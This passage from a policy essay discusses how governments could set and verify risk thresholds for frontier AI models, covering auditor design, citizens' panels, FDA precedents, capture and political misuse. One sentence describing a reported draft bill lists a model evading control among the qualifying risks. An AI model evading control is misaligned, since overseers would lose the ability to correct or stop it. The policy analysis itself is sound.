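An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors reported 7 per cent of plants as breaking the limit for particulates when 59 per cent were. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. The researchers made the changes together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

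Congress could copy all of these measures by having developers pay into a fund, the regulator assign the verifiers, and government scientists secretly retest some of the models. According to the Cato Institute, the June draft would have paid for technical experts within government to check audit results. Retesting can catch a dishonest measurement of what a model does, but it can show that the verifier accepted too much risk only if the government has already set a limit. Public approval of a verifier doesn't extend to every threshold the verifier accepts, so regulatory markets still need a public limit.

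### Asking the people at risk

Most of these designs give the decision to officials or experts. Outsiders could also take part, for example through tripartism, in which a public-interest group gets the same information as the regulator and a seat in negotiations. American groups have so far asked for government standards instead. In a letter to senators, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others urged them to empower the government, "not AI companies", to set binding standards. The letter also called for independent evaluations, but did not ask for a seat for the groups themselves.

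Giving an advocacy group a seat in the process would suit work that can't be opened to public comment, such as judging whether a secret test supports a developer's conclusion. The group's representatives would need security clearance and enough knowledge of biology to challenge the other participants. Few advocacy groups could afford such staff, so the law would probably have to provide funding.

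Surveys can measure tolerance for risk more widely. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters to judge the current risk, the benefit and the acceptable level of risk of 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally thought existing risks were too high, but would accept more risk from things they considered more beneficial. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and people are poor at distinguishing one in 10,000 from one in a million. The study still shows that researchers can ask people what level of risk is acceptable, whereas most AI polls ask only whether they are worried. For example, *Transformer*'s poll for the 2028 election found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown. A regulator could infer from this that voters want more caution, but not how much risk they would accept.

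AI companies have tried broader consultation too. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the result. This was a real attempt to share a decision, but it concerned general principles such as fairness, and Anthropic still decided how to use the answers.

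A citizens' panel could address the weapons question more directly. A regulator might select 100 people by lot and pay them to spend several weekends with virologists, security officials and doctors. It could then ask them to make company D's choice between a looser filter and a stricter one. The panel would not need to see any dangerous material. It would decide how much usefulness to give up for safety, and virologists have no special authority on that question.

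Critics could fairly say that whoever picks the speakers influences the panel's verdict, and that voters can't remove a panel they disagree with. Both are reasons to make the verdict advisory and require the regulator to explain any departure from it. People outside the country who might die in an attack would still have no say in it.

### Expertise, delay, capture and political misuse

The most common objection to public approval is that governments don't know enough. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) criticises a proposed federal framework because there is no agreed method for evaluating CBRN capability, and because CAISI would develop one together with the companies it was measuring. This is a real weakness, but it weakens private thresholds just as much, since a developer that can't reliably measure weapons uplift can't reliably say that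 its model is below the threshold.

Funding would help put public approval into the process. The June draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A later critique, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, faulted the July bill for doing little to set up the body that would carry it out.

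Hadfield suggests that governments gather information before setting standards. Developers would register each frontier model and tell the government in confidence how they had trained it, what tests they had run and what they knew about its dangers. New York and Illinois will register companies, but the companies' disclosure statements don't cover any of this. The government would learn enough to write a threshold later. In the meantime, it could stop a model's sale by suspending its registration, because commercial buyers would have to check that the model was registered. Registration alone would still leave developers to set the threshold.

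Approval also takes time, and a few months is a long time in AI. To speed up drug approvals, Congress has since 1992 let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for deadlines on its decisions. Decisions came faster, but Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved just before a deadline went on to have more safety problems than drugs approved at other times.

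An AI regulator could avoid some of the rush by approving frameworks instead of every model. A developer could release models under an approved framework without waiting, and would need permission only to change the framework. A stricter threshold could take effect at once, subject to later review in case it blocked too much, while a looser one would have to wait for approval. Under this rule, Company C could not have dropped novices from its test on 1 March and released the model on 2 March.

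The companies would certainly try to influence the regulator, and they have already started, although it does not exist yet. In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the bill second-hand. By its account, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's act defines. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control, so on that description a chemical weapon would not count. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported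 that Anthropic said it would revise the bill after the criticism.

Companies may propose laws and Congress can ignore them, but the episode suggests that a regulator would hear from developers constantly and from their critics only when something leaked. A funded seat for a public-interest group would help correct that, as would a second enforcer. The June draft let state attorneys general enforce the law as well, so that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure", as the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office put it.

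The most troubling objection is political misuse, because a body with the power to refuse dangerous models could also refuse a model because its maker had angered the president. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have appointed the Under Secretary for AI Security, which would have put the office close to the White House. But the act required the Secretary to justify a contested order at a hearing and allowed an appeal to the courts.

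Such protections can work. In 2011 FDA scientists concluded that girls of any age could safely buy a morning-after pill without a prescription, but the health secretary overruled them. A federal judge reversed the secretary's decision in 2013, calling it politically motivated and scientifically unjustified. The judge could compare the agency's record with the secretary's explanation. A court reviewing a decision on a weapons threshold would also need the record, including the classified parts, and the officials' explanation, as well as a published standard to hold the officials to.
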